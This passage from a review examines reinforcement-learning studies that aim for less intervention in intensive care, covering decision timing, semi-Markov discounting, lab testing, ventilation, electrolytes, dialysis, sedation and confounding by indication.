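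Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, had to solve this problem to build a data set of insulin decisions from MIMIC-IV. They counted every blood glucose measurement as a decision, because that is when a clinician would probably want advice on the dose. They checked the infusion rate from five minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next measurement if that came sooner. If the rate changed by less than 0.25 units per hour, they labelled the decision "maintain". A model they trained to imitate the clinicians predicted "maintain" less well than stops, increases and decreases (0.82 compared with about 0.90 or more, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Treating each measurement as a decision makes sense for insulin, since glucose readings largely determine the dose. Vasopressors have no such natural decision point, because nurses can adjust them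 whenever the blood pressure on the monitor drifts.

A fixed cost also isn't enough when a treatment's effects outlast the decision to give it. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, propose a method for this case, MINT, which chooses between doing nothing, a treatment that acts at once and a treatment with lasting effects. The state includes a number $z$ for how much of the earlier lasting treatment is still active:

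$$z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the new dose and $\rho$ is the fraction of the old effect that remains after one step. With $\rho = 0.9$, the effect of a dose of 1 shrinks to 0.59 after five steps, and a second dose then raises the total to 1.59. A policy without $z$ in its state could easily give the second dose too early. The state also includes the remaining intervention budget, and the program rules out any action that would exceed it.

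The medical test of MINT used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with one virtual adolescent, one day of meals and a budget of 40. MINT kept blood glucose in the target range 90.9% of the time. A policy with the same information and treatments, but no separate choice of whether to act, did so 64.7% of the time. Glucose never fell below the range under any method, but this can't be credited to MINT because every method ran with a safety layer that blocked doses likely to cause low glucose.

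Two algorithms that handled the budget through a cost signal made the fewest interventions, around 30, but they gave too little insulin and kept glucose in range only 11% to 12% of the time. Mguni and colleagues attribute this to the type of learning algorithm and the short training rather than to the cost signal, which seems right, since a similar algorithm without the signal did about as badly. Still, ranking the methods by number of interventions alone would have favored the worst ones.

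To use MINT's approach with intensive care records, researchers would need exact start and stop times for every dose and a decay rate for every drug. That rate varies between patients, especially when the kidneys or liver are failing.

### Choosing how long to hold a treatment

Another way to avoid a decision at every step is to let the policy choose when it will next decide. *TempoRL* (2021) describes a policy that learns how many steps to repeat each action before choosing a new one. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *When to Sense and Control?*, do something similar in continuous time. At each interaction, their policy receives a measurement of the state $x$, sets a control $u_i$ (such as a dose) and chooses a duration $\tau_i$ for which to hold it. Its objective is

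$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} b(x_t,u_i)\,dt \; - \; c\right)\right], \qquad t_i = t_{i-1} + \tau_i$$

where $b$ is the reward per unit of time, $c$ is the cost of an interaction and $K$ is the number of interactions. Designers set a shortest and a longest permitted hold. Treven and colleagues show that adding the time left and the reward so far to the state turns this into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. In a second version, $K$ has a fixed maximum and there is no cost.

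The clearest demonstration is a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing upright and balance. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per interaction cut the number of interactions from 200 to 24. The policy held the motor at full force for long periods on the way up, then made frequent small corrections at the top, where the pendulum is unstable. It still completed the task when limited to five interactions. Across the experiments, a higher penalty usually lowered the reward slightly, and more randomness in the system led to more interactions.

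These results come from simulated tests and are not clinical evidence. The program could practise on the pendulum as often as it needed to, and failed attempts hurt nobody. The policy also gets no new measurements until a hold ends. That may be acceptable in a greenhouse, another of the tests, but a patient's blood pressure can collapse one hour into a six-hour hold.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, try to make the time between interactions safe. Suppose $g(x) \le 0$ means that a patient in state $x$ is within a safety limit. At each interaction $k$, their method requires

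$$g(x_k) + m(\tau_k) \le 0$$

where the margin $m$ covers how far the patient's condition might plausibly drift during the hold. A longer hold needs a larger margin, so the policy can leave a patient alone for a long time only if she is well clear of the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulator built from the records of a single MIMIC-III sepsis patient, with at most eight interactions and an upper limit of 8.5 mmol/L on lactate. An algorithm that had the safety constraint and could choose when to act kept lactate within the limit in every run, judged after the first 20 hours. The same algorithm with evenly spaced interactions did so in 0.6% of runs. Two algorithms with free timing but no safety constraint did so in 26% and 3% of runs, so most of the benefit came from combining the constraint with free timing. To keep training stable, they replaced the growing margin with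 a constant one, so they didn't test the rule quite as their theory states it. They also trained the program in the simulator rather than purely from records.

Learning from records alone to hold treatments unchanged would be harder, because the records contain only the holds that clinicians chose. Clinicians can leave a dose unchanged for six hours when a patient is stable, and step in earlier otherwise. Long holds in the records are therefore mostly from patients who were doing well, and a program could wrongly learn that long holds are safe for everyone.

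### Discounting by elapsed time

When the time between decisions varies, the usual Bellman update gives wrong values, because it discounts once per decision however long the wait. A semi-Markov decision process corrects this by including the elapsed time. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, apply the correction to several offline algorithms. If $k$ units of time pass between a decision in state $s$ and the next one in state $s'$, the update is

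$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\rho + \gamma^{k} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right], \qquad \rho = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{j} r_{t+j+1}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far each new observation moves the estimate, and $\rho$ (unrelated to the decay rate in MINT) is the sum of the discounted rewards during the interval. The fixed-step update uses a single reward $r$ instead of $\rho$, and $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^k$.

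The difference matters a great deal when one plan involves fewer decisions than another. Suppose a patient would survive a 72-hour stay under either of two plans, for a reward of 100 at the end, and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per four hours. One plan involves a decision every four hours, or 18 in all, and the other involves one every 12 hours, or six in all. The fixed-step update values the first plan at $0.99^{17} \times 100 = 84.3$ and the second at $0.99^{5} \times 100 = 95.1$. The semi-Markov update, with $k = 3$ for each 12-hour interval, gives 84.3 for both. The fixed-step update thus gives the plan with fewer decisions almost 11 extra points, even though the patient's outcome is the same.

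The bias can go in the opposite direction when rewards arrive along the way. If every four hours in the target blood pressure range earns 1 point, a successful 12-hour hold earns $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 = 2.97$ points, but a program that treats the hold as one step records only 1 point.

Fatemi and colleagues demonstrated the first kind of error on a small grid, where a player earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for crossing the third row anywhere except in the rightmost column. Each move covered one, two or four squares, depending on where the player was. The fixed-step algorithms ignored these lengths and learned a route that looked quicker but incurred the penalty. All three semi-Markov versions learned the better route.

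The team then studied warfarin, a blood thinner that patients take at home, using data on 28,444 patients from four randomised trials. Clinic visits were between one day and three months apart. When the researchers divided the records into one-day steps and filled the gaps by interpolation, the learned policy nearly always kept the dose the same. This was because most of the days between visits had become artificial decisions to maintain the dose, which far outnumbered the real decisions. The semi-Markov policy changed doses in a pattern closer to the clinicians', with a slight tendency towards increases. Fixed steps can therefore also produce a policy that acts too rarely, and a low number of interventions may be an artefact of how researchers prepared the data.

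The semi-Markov update requires the rewards between decisions. For warfarin, Fatemi and colleagues assumed that the blood's clotting measure changes linearly between visits, which has support in the medical literature. It would be much bolder to assume the same about lactate between two blood tests in a patient with sepsis. A reward that depends only on survival avoids this problem because it is zero until the end of the episode.

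Frost and Harris provide intensive care data for this kind of learning, with 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 patients, each kept at its actual time. They trained each of two offline algorithms under two discounts, a fixed 0.95 per decision and $0.999^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the number of minutes to the next decision. The two discounts agree when glucose checks are about 51 minutes apart, but after a four-hour gap the second is 0.79. The choice of discount changed the estimated return for both algorithms. The highest estimate came from a policy both trained and evaluated with the time-based discount, so the result is clearer evidence that timing assumptions matter than that patients would do better.

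Semi-Markov learning keeps the calculation from favouring one schedule over another, but a policy still needs a penalty or limit on interventions to make it act less. The method also depends on accurate decision times, which the records may lack because nurses sometimes chart a change well after making it.

### Decision points in hypotension treatment

Researchers can also search the records for moments when clinicians had a real choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* that past records can support a recommendation only where clinicians treated similar patients differently. They studied hypotension (low blood pressure) in MIMIC-III, with four possible actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both.

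They measured the similarity of two patient states $x$ and $x'$ by

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\lVert w \odot (x - x') \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each difference by its own weight. A program chose the weights $w$ that best predicted the clinicians' treatments, so a difference in lactate counts for more than a difference in potassium if it does more to explain what doctors did. Identical states have a similarity of 1, and states with a similarity of at least 0.95 are neighbours. An action is an option in a given state if at least 20 neighbours received it. A state with two or more options is a *decision point*.

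The researchers then grouped similar decision points into regions and removed all other hours. They merged consecutive hours in the same region into one visit and combined the treatments given during it. Suppose a patient spends two hours in a condition that all doctors treat alike, then three hours in region A, where she gets fluids and later a vasopressor. After another hour that isn't a decision point, she spends an hour untreated in region B, and she survives. Her seven hours become two decisions, both treatments in A and no treatment in B, followed by the outcome. From 555,196 hourly transitions in 11,739 training stays, the researchers derived 33 regions, compared with the AI Clinician's 750 states.

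Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), much the same team, developed the method further in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, a study of 15,653 stays. They used each patient's first intensive care stay, up to hour 72, if it included at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg. Only the hours below that threshold could be decision points. This left 102,844 time points in the training data, which the method reduced to 19 decision regions. Each region is a kind of situation, and one patient can pass through several. Outside these regions, the model assumes that clinicians carry on as usual.

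A policy with 19 entries is short enough for a doctor to read in full. The researchers learned three such policies, which mostly agreed, using a different reward for each, based on survival, estimated risk of death or blood pressure. The policies were also slightly more sparing than the doctors. The clinicians' most common choice included a vasopressor in 10 of the 19 regions, while the learned policies tended to recommend vasopressors in seven or eight.

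Clinicians who inspected the recommendations found some of them sensible. In one region, blood pressure was slightly low but the other measurements, including lactate and urine output, looked reassuring. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three policies recommended no treatment. The policies' recommendation fits the view that some patients tolerate mildly low blood pressure well.

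Other recommendations looked doubtful. In two regions, the policies favoured fluids plus a vasopressor for patients who had already received high doses. Doctors often held back the fluids in one of these regions, probably because the patients needed a lot of oxygen and extra fluid could enter their lungs. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, two of the policies recommended no treatment. Like Tang and colleagues, the researchers suggest that these patients were likely to die regardless of treatment, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from the next such patient. With 750 states and 25 actions, a doctor could easily have missed recommendations like these.

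The records don't show why doctors chose differently. Two patients may match on all the recorded variables while the doctor can see that one of them is grey and confused. The doctor would then have good reason to treat them differently, but the method would classify the difference as a disagreement. To check, Zhang and colleagues read the progress notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation. The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off a vasopressor "as tolerated", but no reasons for specific actions. They accept that unrecorded differences between patients may explain some of the decision regions.

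Compressing the records also discards the time between decisions. The 2022 study applied a discount of 0.98 for each visit to a region, whether the visit lasted one hour or ten. Fatemi and colleagues describe this fixed-step error. It probably did little harm here, because earlier versions gave consistent recommendations with discounts of 0.95 and 0.9.

In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to safety with an algorithm that departs from the clinicians' practice only in states that appear often in the data. This lets them prove a limit on how much worse than the clinicians the algorithm might do, and the limit doesn't loosen as the number of possible states and actions grows. However, decision points exist only where doctors disagree, so the policy preserves any overtreatment that nearly all doctors share, much as the penalty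 of Weisenthal and colleagues would.

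## ICU policies that intervene less: tests, ventilation, dialysis and drugs

Nearly all doctors probably order too many routine blood tests. Several doctors may order the same test for one patient, and standing orders repeat until somebody cancels them. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) reports that around 95% of intensive care patients have low haemoglobin by the third day, and drawing blood contributes to this. *ExOSITO* (Ji, Amaral and colleagues, 2025) still describes over-ordering as frequent in most hospitals.

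### Blood tests

Cheng and colleagues learned a policy for ordering lab tests from the records of 6,060 MIMIC-III patients who spent one to 20 days in intensive care. Every hour, the policy decides whether to order each of four tests: white blood cell count, lactate, and two measures of kidney function, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen.

A program has to estimate a test's result to judge whether the test is worth doing. The researchers used a multi-output Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits smooth curves through irregularly timed measurements. It also uses the correlations between different measurements, so a change in blood pressure can shift the forecast for lactate. For each hour, the model gives an expected value and a standard deviation, which generally grows with the time since the last measurement. The policy's state includes these forecasts, the last measured results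 and the time since each test.

Four rewards apply to each order:

- A test earns 1 point if the forecast SOFA score, a 0-to-24 measure of organ failure, has just risen by 2 or more.
- It earns a point for each kind of treatment (antibiotics, vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis) that the patient receives in the next hour, on the assumption that the result was useful for that decision.
- It earns $\max(0,\, |m-y|/\sigma - c)$, where $m$ is the forecast, $y$ is the last result, $\sigma$ puts different tests on one scale and $c$ is a threshold.
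- It costs $e^{-\Delta/6}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of hours since the last such test. That is 0.85 after one hour, 0.37 after six and 0.02 after a day.

These rewards don't fully capture a test's value. A test just before dialysis earns a point even if the doctors had already decided on dialysis. The third reward is based on changes that the model already predicts, so it gives no extra credit for a test that would reveal an unexpected change.

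The program learns a separate Q-value for each reward and recommends a test only if ordering it scores higher than not ordering it on all four. Since every order has a cost, this rule would recommend few tests, if any. The researchers therefore allowed ordering to score worse on cost by up to a set margin. They chose the margin so that the policy recommended about as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training data. They also added a test at the end of any 24 hours without a recommendation.

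On 2,424 held-out admissions, Cheng and colleagues counted 12,358 recommendations for a white cell count, 44% fewer than the doctors' 22,172 orders. For lactate the reduction was 27%. These reductions are surprising because the policy was tuned to order as many tests as the doctors, and the counting rule probably explains them. When the policy recommended a test several times with no doctor's order in between, only the first recommendation counted. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is fair, because the later recommendations take no account of the result that the first test would have given. But under this rule, even a policy that recommended a white cell count every hour would be credited with at most one more order per patient than the doctors placed, so the result doesn't show that a hospital would save 44% of its tests.

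Ordering fewer tests may not reduce the number of blood draws either. The cohort's records contain 67,565 creatinine results and 66,746 blood urea nitrogen results. These nearly equal counts are consistent with laboratories usually running both tests on the same sample. In that case, cancelling only one of them would not spare the patient a blood draw. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a more realistic unit, the panel. Its policy orders one of six panels, such as a blood gas or a set of liver tests, to help predict sepsis in the next 24 hours.

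Testing is still a sensible place to begin. Cheng and colleagues argue that the low risk to patients makes a trial easier to start. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, and a doctor who needs a missing result can order the test an hour later. Monitors track heart rate and blood pressure in the meantime, and the doctor still decides on treatment. Some risk remains, because a late lactate result can delay treatment for shock.

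### What a missing test costs later

Chang, Mai and Goldenberg (2019), in *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL*, valued tests by how much they improve a prediction. They first trained a neural network on MIMIC-III to predict death within 24 hours, then learned a policy that chooses among 39 measurements every half hour. The reward is

$$r = g - \lambda n$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements, $\lambda$ is the price of each and $g$ is how far the predicted probability moves towards the truth. If a measurement raises the predicted risk from 0.3 to 0.4, it earns 0.1 for a patient who died and loses 0.1 for one who survived.

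The policy made 31% fewer measurements than the doctors' schedule for the same estimated information gain. A scaled-up version of Cheng and colleagues' approach, which treats each test independently, made 12% fewer. The 31% figure doesn't directly show how much less blood would be drawn, because the 39 measurements include blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and all count equally.

Neither study accounts for the information doctors would lose by skipping tests. At each step, both policies based their recommendations on the history of tests doctors had ordered, including tests the policy would have skipped. On a real ward, the results of skipped tests would be missing from that history, and the gaps would accumulate.

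Suppose a patient's last lactate was 2.0 mmol/L, and that lactate drifts at random with a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{\Delta}$ after $\Delta$ hours. After four hours the standard deviation is 0.6, and the chance that lactate is above 4 is about 1 in 2,300. After 16 hours the standard deviation is 1.2 and the chance is about 1 in 21. A treatment policy that carries the last value forward would still use 2.0. The numbers are invented, but the chance of missing a dangerous rise does grow much faster than the gap between tests.

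The treatment policy would also receive inputs unlike those it learned from. Chang and colleagues raise this problem for their own predictor, which they trained on measurements made on the doctors' schedule. They suggest collecting data under the new schedule, retraining the predictor and then relearning the policy, but this requires using the new schedule on patients first. They also leave for later work which tests lead to better treatment, which matters more to a patient than a better forecast of death.

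### Weaning from the ventilator

Some of the same Princeton researchers had already studied a more consequential intervention, mechanical ventilation. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to decide when to take patients off the ventilator and how heavily to sedate them until then. They used 1,800 MIMIC-III admissions for training and 664 for testing, all involving patients who had spent more than 24 hours on a ventilator. Every ten minutes, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to use, giving eight possible actions.

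The reward penalises time on the ventilator, unstable vital signs and reintubation (putting the breathing tube back in), and gives a large bonus for removing the tube successfully. Reducing time on the ventilator was therefore an explicit aim, but Prasad and colleagues don't report how many hours of ventilation the policy would save.

They report instead that the policy agreed with the doctors about ventilation in roughly 85% of steps and about sedation in 58%. The ventilation figure is less impressive than it sounds, because doctors rarely change whether a patient is ventilated. Five days on a ventilator contain 720 ten-minute steps, and a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would match the doctors on every step except the one when they removed the tube. Over the same five days, 85% agreement means about 18 hours of disagreement.

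Admissions in which doctors had matched the policy exactly had no reintubations, and the average number of reintubations rose with the degree of disagreement. This is only weak evidence that following the policy prevents reintubation. A patient whose lungs fail repeatedly goes on and off the ventilator several times, so doctors have more chances to depart from the policy, whether or not its recommendations are better.

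A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded everyone who died in hospital, on the grounds that factors other than weaning largely explain those deaths. The training data therefore leave out any patient who died because the tube was removed too early, so the program had no fatal mistakes to learn from. The researchers also point out that the policy was sensitive to the relative weights in the reward. Their work is best read as an early demonstration that the problem could be set up at all.

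### Potassium and magnesium

Prasad later led a study with a clearer penalty for each treatment. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) covers potassium, magnesium and phosphate, which staff replace by mouth or into a vein when blood levels are low. It uses records of 13,234 visits to three Pennsylvania hospitals. In each six-hour step, the policy chooses whether to give a supplement, then the route, the dose and the infusion time. The reward includes a penalty for levels outside the normal range and another for each dose, which is usually larger for the intravenous route.

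Doctors had ordered 73% of potassium replacements and 88% of magnesium replacements when the level was already normal or high. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset* describes much the same pattern at another hospital. The Pennsylvania researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain a set of decisions. The weights on the cost of potassium were slightly negative, as if doctors saw some value in giving a dose for its own sake.

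When replacements carried a penalty, the learned policy recommended potassium 61.7% less often and magnesium 63.9% less often than doctors gave them. Intravenous potassium fell by 75% and oral potassium by 50%. A policy learned from Pennsylvania data also recommended fewer replacements when the team applied it to MIMIC-IV.

This reduction in potassium doses is the most straightforward in the literature on learned ICU policies, but learning contributed little to it. The reward does not increase when a dose raises a level that is already normal, so such a dose can help only by preventing a later fall. A one-line rule against replacing potassium at normal or high levels would have removed 73% of the doses, more than the learned policy did. The policy's timing is more likely to be useful, since it tended to recommend potassium sooner after a level had dropped.

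The estimated benefit is a higher value of the same reward, which doesn't measure heart rhythm or survival. Doctors sometimes keep potassium in the upper part of the normal range to protect the heart, and this reward counts that practice as waste. The paper reports savings of $790 per visit, but its totals for the 6,164 test visits fall from $519,000 to $156,000, which is a saving of about $59 per visit.

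### When to start dialysis

Dialysis filters the blood when the kidneys fail. It needs a large catheter in a vein, and some patients' kidneys recover without it. Large trials comparing early and delayed starts have found no significant difference in average patient outcomes, but some patients may still benefit from an early start.

French researchers tried to identify them with data from 3,748 MIMIC-III patients who had severe acute kidney injury and needed a ventilator or drugs to support the circulation. Their policy decides at 0, 24 and 48 hours whether to start dialysis within the next day. The reward is the number of days, out of 60, that a patient spends alive and out of hospital, with zero for anyone who dies in hospital. It doesn't penalize dialysis, but a policy can't score well by keeping patients alive in intensive care indefinitely.

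The researchers worked backwards from the last decision, estimating the Q-value of starting dialysis minus the Q-value of waiting. They then defined a "crude" strategy, which starts dialysis whenever the estimated difference is positive, and a "stringent" one, which starts it only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero. If dialysis is estimated to add eight days for a patient, with an interval from −2 to 18, the crude strategy starts it and the stringent one waits.

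They tested both strategies on 931 patients from two French trials, AKIKI and AKIKI2.

| Strategy | Patients starting dialysis within three days | Estimated gain in days alive and out of hospital (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 38% | – |
| Crude | 53% | 13.7 (−5.3 to 35.7) |
| Stringent | 14% | 14.9 (−3.2 to 39.2) |

The crude strategy, which aims only at a good outcome, would treat more patients than doctors do. The stringent one would treat fewer than half as many as doctors, with about the same estimated gain. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include harm, and each is about 40 days wide on a 60-day scale. Patients in the test averaged 14.2 days alive and out of hospital, so the estimates imply that better timing of dialysis would roughly double that figure. That would be an extraordinary effect for a treatment whose timing has made no clear difference in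 trials.

The test used data from trials that randomly assigned patients to earlier or later dialysis, but it included only patients treated under the standard delayed strategy. Doctors decided when these patients started dialysis, so the comparison still depends on adjusting for how ill they were. This makes the evidence weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison. The test does show that the result isn't confined to one Boston hospital.

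The stringent strategy chooses the least invasive of the actions the data can't clearly separate so, like any such rule, it treats fewer people when it has less data. The estimate that 14% of patients should start treatment therefore partly reflects how many patients MIMIC-III contains.

A Belgian study had a similar result with a simpler method. *Timing of dialysis in acute kidney injury using routinely collected data* compares 81 rules, fixed in advance, on the records of 5,622 patients at Ghent University Hospital. Each rule sets thresholds of potassium, blood acidity or low urine output for starting dialysis. One that waits for severe abnormalities, such as a potassium level of 7 mmol/L, had an estimated 30-day mortality in intensive care of 10.5% (95% interval 9.5% to 11.7%), compared with 12.7% (11.9% to 13.6%) under usual care. These intervals are much narrower, but the best of 81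 rules will tend to look better than it is, because chance affects which rule ranks first.

### Sedation and pain relief

A policy may also recommend less of a drug although its reward never mentions the amount. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning Policies for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on MIMIC-IV, using 47,144 stays by 30,087 adults. Each policy sets hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. A neural network summarises the patient's history, and a penalty keeps the recommended doses close to those that clinicians gave. The reward at hour $t$ of a stay lasting $T$ hours is

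$$r_t = -w_p\,\frac{p_t}{T\,p_{\max}} \;-\; w_m\, d_t$$

where $p_t$ is the reported pain score, $p_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, and $d_t$ is 1 in the final hour if the patient dies in hospital or within 30 days of discharge and 0 otherwise. The pain-only policy has $w_m = 0$. The other policy has $w_m = 10\,w_p$, so that, before discounting, a whole stay at maximum pain counts as much as a 10-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. Discounting weakens this protection in long stays. At 0.99 per hour, a death ten days ahead counts only 9% as much as an immediate one.

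On the held-out stays, both policies mostly recommended doses similar to the clinicians', but they differed from each other for patients with many other illnesses. For these patients, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids, while the policy whose objective included survival limited opioids and recommended steadier use of propofol. This substitutes one drug for another, and the study doesn't claim that it reduces sedation overall.

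Patients whose treatment resembled either policy reported less pain, but they died more often under treatment like the pain-only policy and less often under treatment like the other. Propofol accounted for most of the second policy's association with survival. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the effects as modest associations.

Other explanations are plausible. Dying patients often receive high doses of opioids for comfort, so an opioid-heavy policy would resemble their treatment even if the drugs did not shorten anyone's life. Propofol lowers blood pressure, and doctors tend to avoid it in patients whose blood pressure is already poor, so patients who get it steadily may have been healthier to begin with. The study does establish that the choice of reward matters. A reward that omits death can favour treatment typical of patients who die, because a deeply sedated patient reports little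 pain.

### A reward learned from discharge summaries

Survival and pain scores leave out much of what doctors mean by a good course of treatment. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture more of it from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A large language model scored each summary from 1 (a rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). On 150 summaries, it agreed with three clinicians almost as well as they agreed with one another.

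The researchers then trained a network to give every state and action a reward, such that stays with better scores have higher totals. For stays $i$ and $j$ with totals $R_i$ and $R_j$, the modelled probability that $i$ is the better one is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. Pairs get more weight in training if their scores are far apart and if the summaries contain a lot of information about sepsis.

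The rest of the set-up follows the AI Clinician's, using 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV. Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm to train policies on their own reward and on three conventional rewards: one based on survival alone, one on organ failure and lactate, and one on an early-warning score. They then measured how far each patient's actual treatment was from each policy's recommendations and related this distance to outcomes, adjusting for age and illness at the start.

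For mortality, the new reward did about as well as survival alone. Each standard deviation of distance from the policy was associated with 62% higher odds of death for the new policy and 65% for the survival-only policy. The policies differed most in the amount of treatment. Each standard deviation of distance was associated with an extra 61 mL of fluid per four-hour step for the new policy, compared with 18 mL for the survival-only policy. For vasopressors, the figures were 4.9 and 3.6 micrograms. The pattern was similar but less distinct among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, where the extra fluid was 50 mL for the new policy and 44 mL for the policy based on the early-warning score.

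Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that their policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment, but the measure can't show that, because part of the association comes from how distance is calculated. For a policy that never treats anyone, each patient's distance is the amount of treatment the patient received, so greater distance would always mean more fluid and vasopressor. Since sicker patients receive more of both, greater distance would probably go with more deaths too. A policy of doing nothing could therefore score very well on this test. Tan and colleagues also compare their policy with policies trained on other rewards, and don't report whether it would give less treatment in total than doctors gave. For very sick patients, it shifts towards moderate fluid doses, while doctors mostly chose low ones.

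The reward may be biased in the same way. Very ill patients tend to have both high doses and bad summaries, so the network can learn to score high doses as bad even though the language model had no instruction to penalise them. The network still favoured moderate over minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure, so it had adjusted for severity to some degree.

### How the reductions compare

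| Treatment | Was less treatment an explicit aim? | Reported change | Evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blood tests | Yes, a cost per test | 44% fewer white cell counts, 27% fewer lactate tests | Estimated reward only |
| 39 measurements | Yes, a cost per measurement | 31% fewer | Predicted risk of death only |
| Ventilation | Yes, a penalty for time | None reported | Association with fewer reintubations |
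| Potassium and magnesium | Yes, a cost per dose | 62% and 64% fewer | Estimated reward only |
| Dialysis, stringent | Indirectly, through a demand for clear benefit | 14% of patients instead of 38% | Adjusted estimate that includes harm |
| Opioids | No | Lower doses than a pain-only policy for complex patients | Association with survival |
| Fluids and vasopressors | No | No total compared with doctors | Association with survival and recovery |

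Studies that penalise the intervention report the reductions that are easiest to count, but they provide the least evidence about whether patients would fare as well. None of the studies sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on lost survival and then minimises treatment within it. Without such a limit, "near-optimal" is not quantified, and a 60% reduction in treatment might lead to no additional deaths or several.

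None of these studies uses patient records to compare the policies on tests and electrolytes with simple rules, which would be a natural comparison. Some hospitals have already used such rules. Chang and colleagues cite a children's intensive care unit where a simple rule cut the frequency of blood tests by 87%, and adult units that reduced the cost of testing with no rise in deaths or readmissions.

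## Data coverage: what the records can say about untried treatment

A program that recommends less treatment has to estimate how patients would have fared without the treatment they received. No record contains that outcome, so the program compares treated patients with similar untreated ones. In intensive care these groups usually differ even before treatment, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias in the comparison confounding by indication.

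### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Doctors treat one in ten of the mildly ill patients and nine in ten of the severely ill ones.

| | Untreated | Deaths | Treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 4 (4%) |
| Severe | 100 | 60 (60%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) | 1,000 | 364 (36.4%) |

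The treatment lowers mortality in both groups, but overall, treated patients die more than three times as often as untreated ones because most treated patients were already severely ill. If patients of equal severity are otherwise alike, mortality would be 32.5% with nobody treated and 22% with everybody treated.

When the records include severity, a sparing policy does well. Treatment raises a mild patient's chance of survival by only one percentage point, so a per-step slack of $\delta = 0.02$ leaves mild patients untreated while severe patients still get the drug. Mortality is then 22.5%, compared with 23.45% under the doctors' decisions, and the policy uses half as many treatments as treating everybody.

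When the records don't include severity, all 2,000 patients fall into one state. Estimated survival is 89.5% without treatment and 63.6% with it, so the policy treats nobody. Its estimated mortality is 10.5%, but 32.5% of patients die under it.

Real records lie in between, since lactate and blood pressure are imperfect measures of severity. Suppose they correctly classify 90% of mild patients and 90% of severe patients, whether or not the patient was treated. Treatment still looks harmful in both categories. Among patients recorded as mild, 22.0% of the treated die, compared with 5.7% of the untreated. Among those recorded as severe, 39.6% of the treated die, compared with 32.5% of the untreated.

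Like this bias, a preference for fewer interventions makes a policy less likely to treat. If the records are right for 95% of patients, treatment appears to save 2.5 of every 100 patients recorded as severe, when it really saves 19. An ordinary policy would still treat them. A policy with a slack of 0.03 would not, because the apparent benefit is smaller than the slack, and 19 more of every 100 would die. A slack meant to exclude only small benefits can therefore exclude large ones that confounding has made look small.

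Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is when doctors avoid giving it to the sickest patients, as may have happened with propofol. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors because a patient is deteriorating, so for these treatments confounding is more likely to create a bias towards too little treatment.

### What has to hold

Learning from records depends on three main assumptions. A patient's recorded history up to decision $t$, including earlier treatments, is $h_t$, and the behaviour policy is $\pi_b$.

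*Positivity* requires that

$$\pi_b(a \mid h_t) > 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \pi(a \mid h_t) > 0$$

Any treatment that the new policy $\pi$ might give such patients must be one that doctors sometimes gave them. Giving nothing counts as a treatment here, so a policy that withholds vasopressors in deep shock meets this condition only if the records include patients in deep shock who went without them.

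*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how those patients would fare under any given treatment:

$$A_t \perp \text{(outcomes under every possible treatment)} \mid h_t$$

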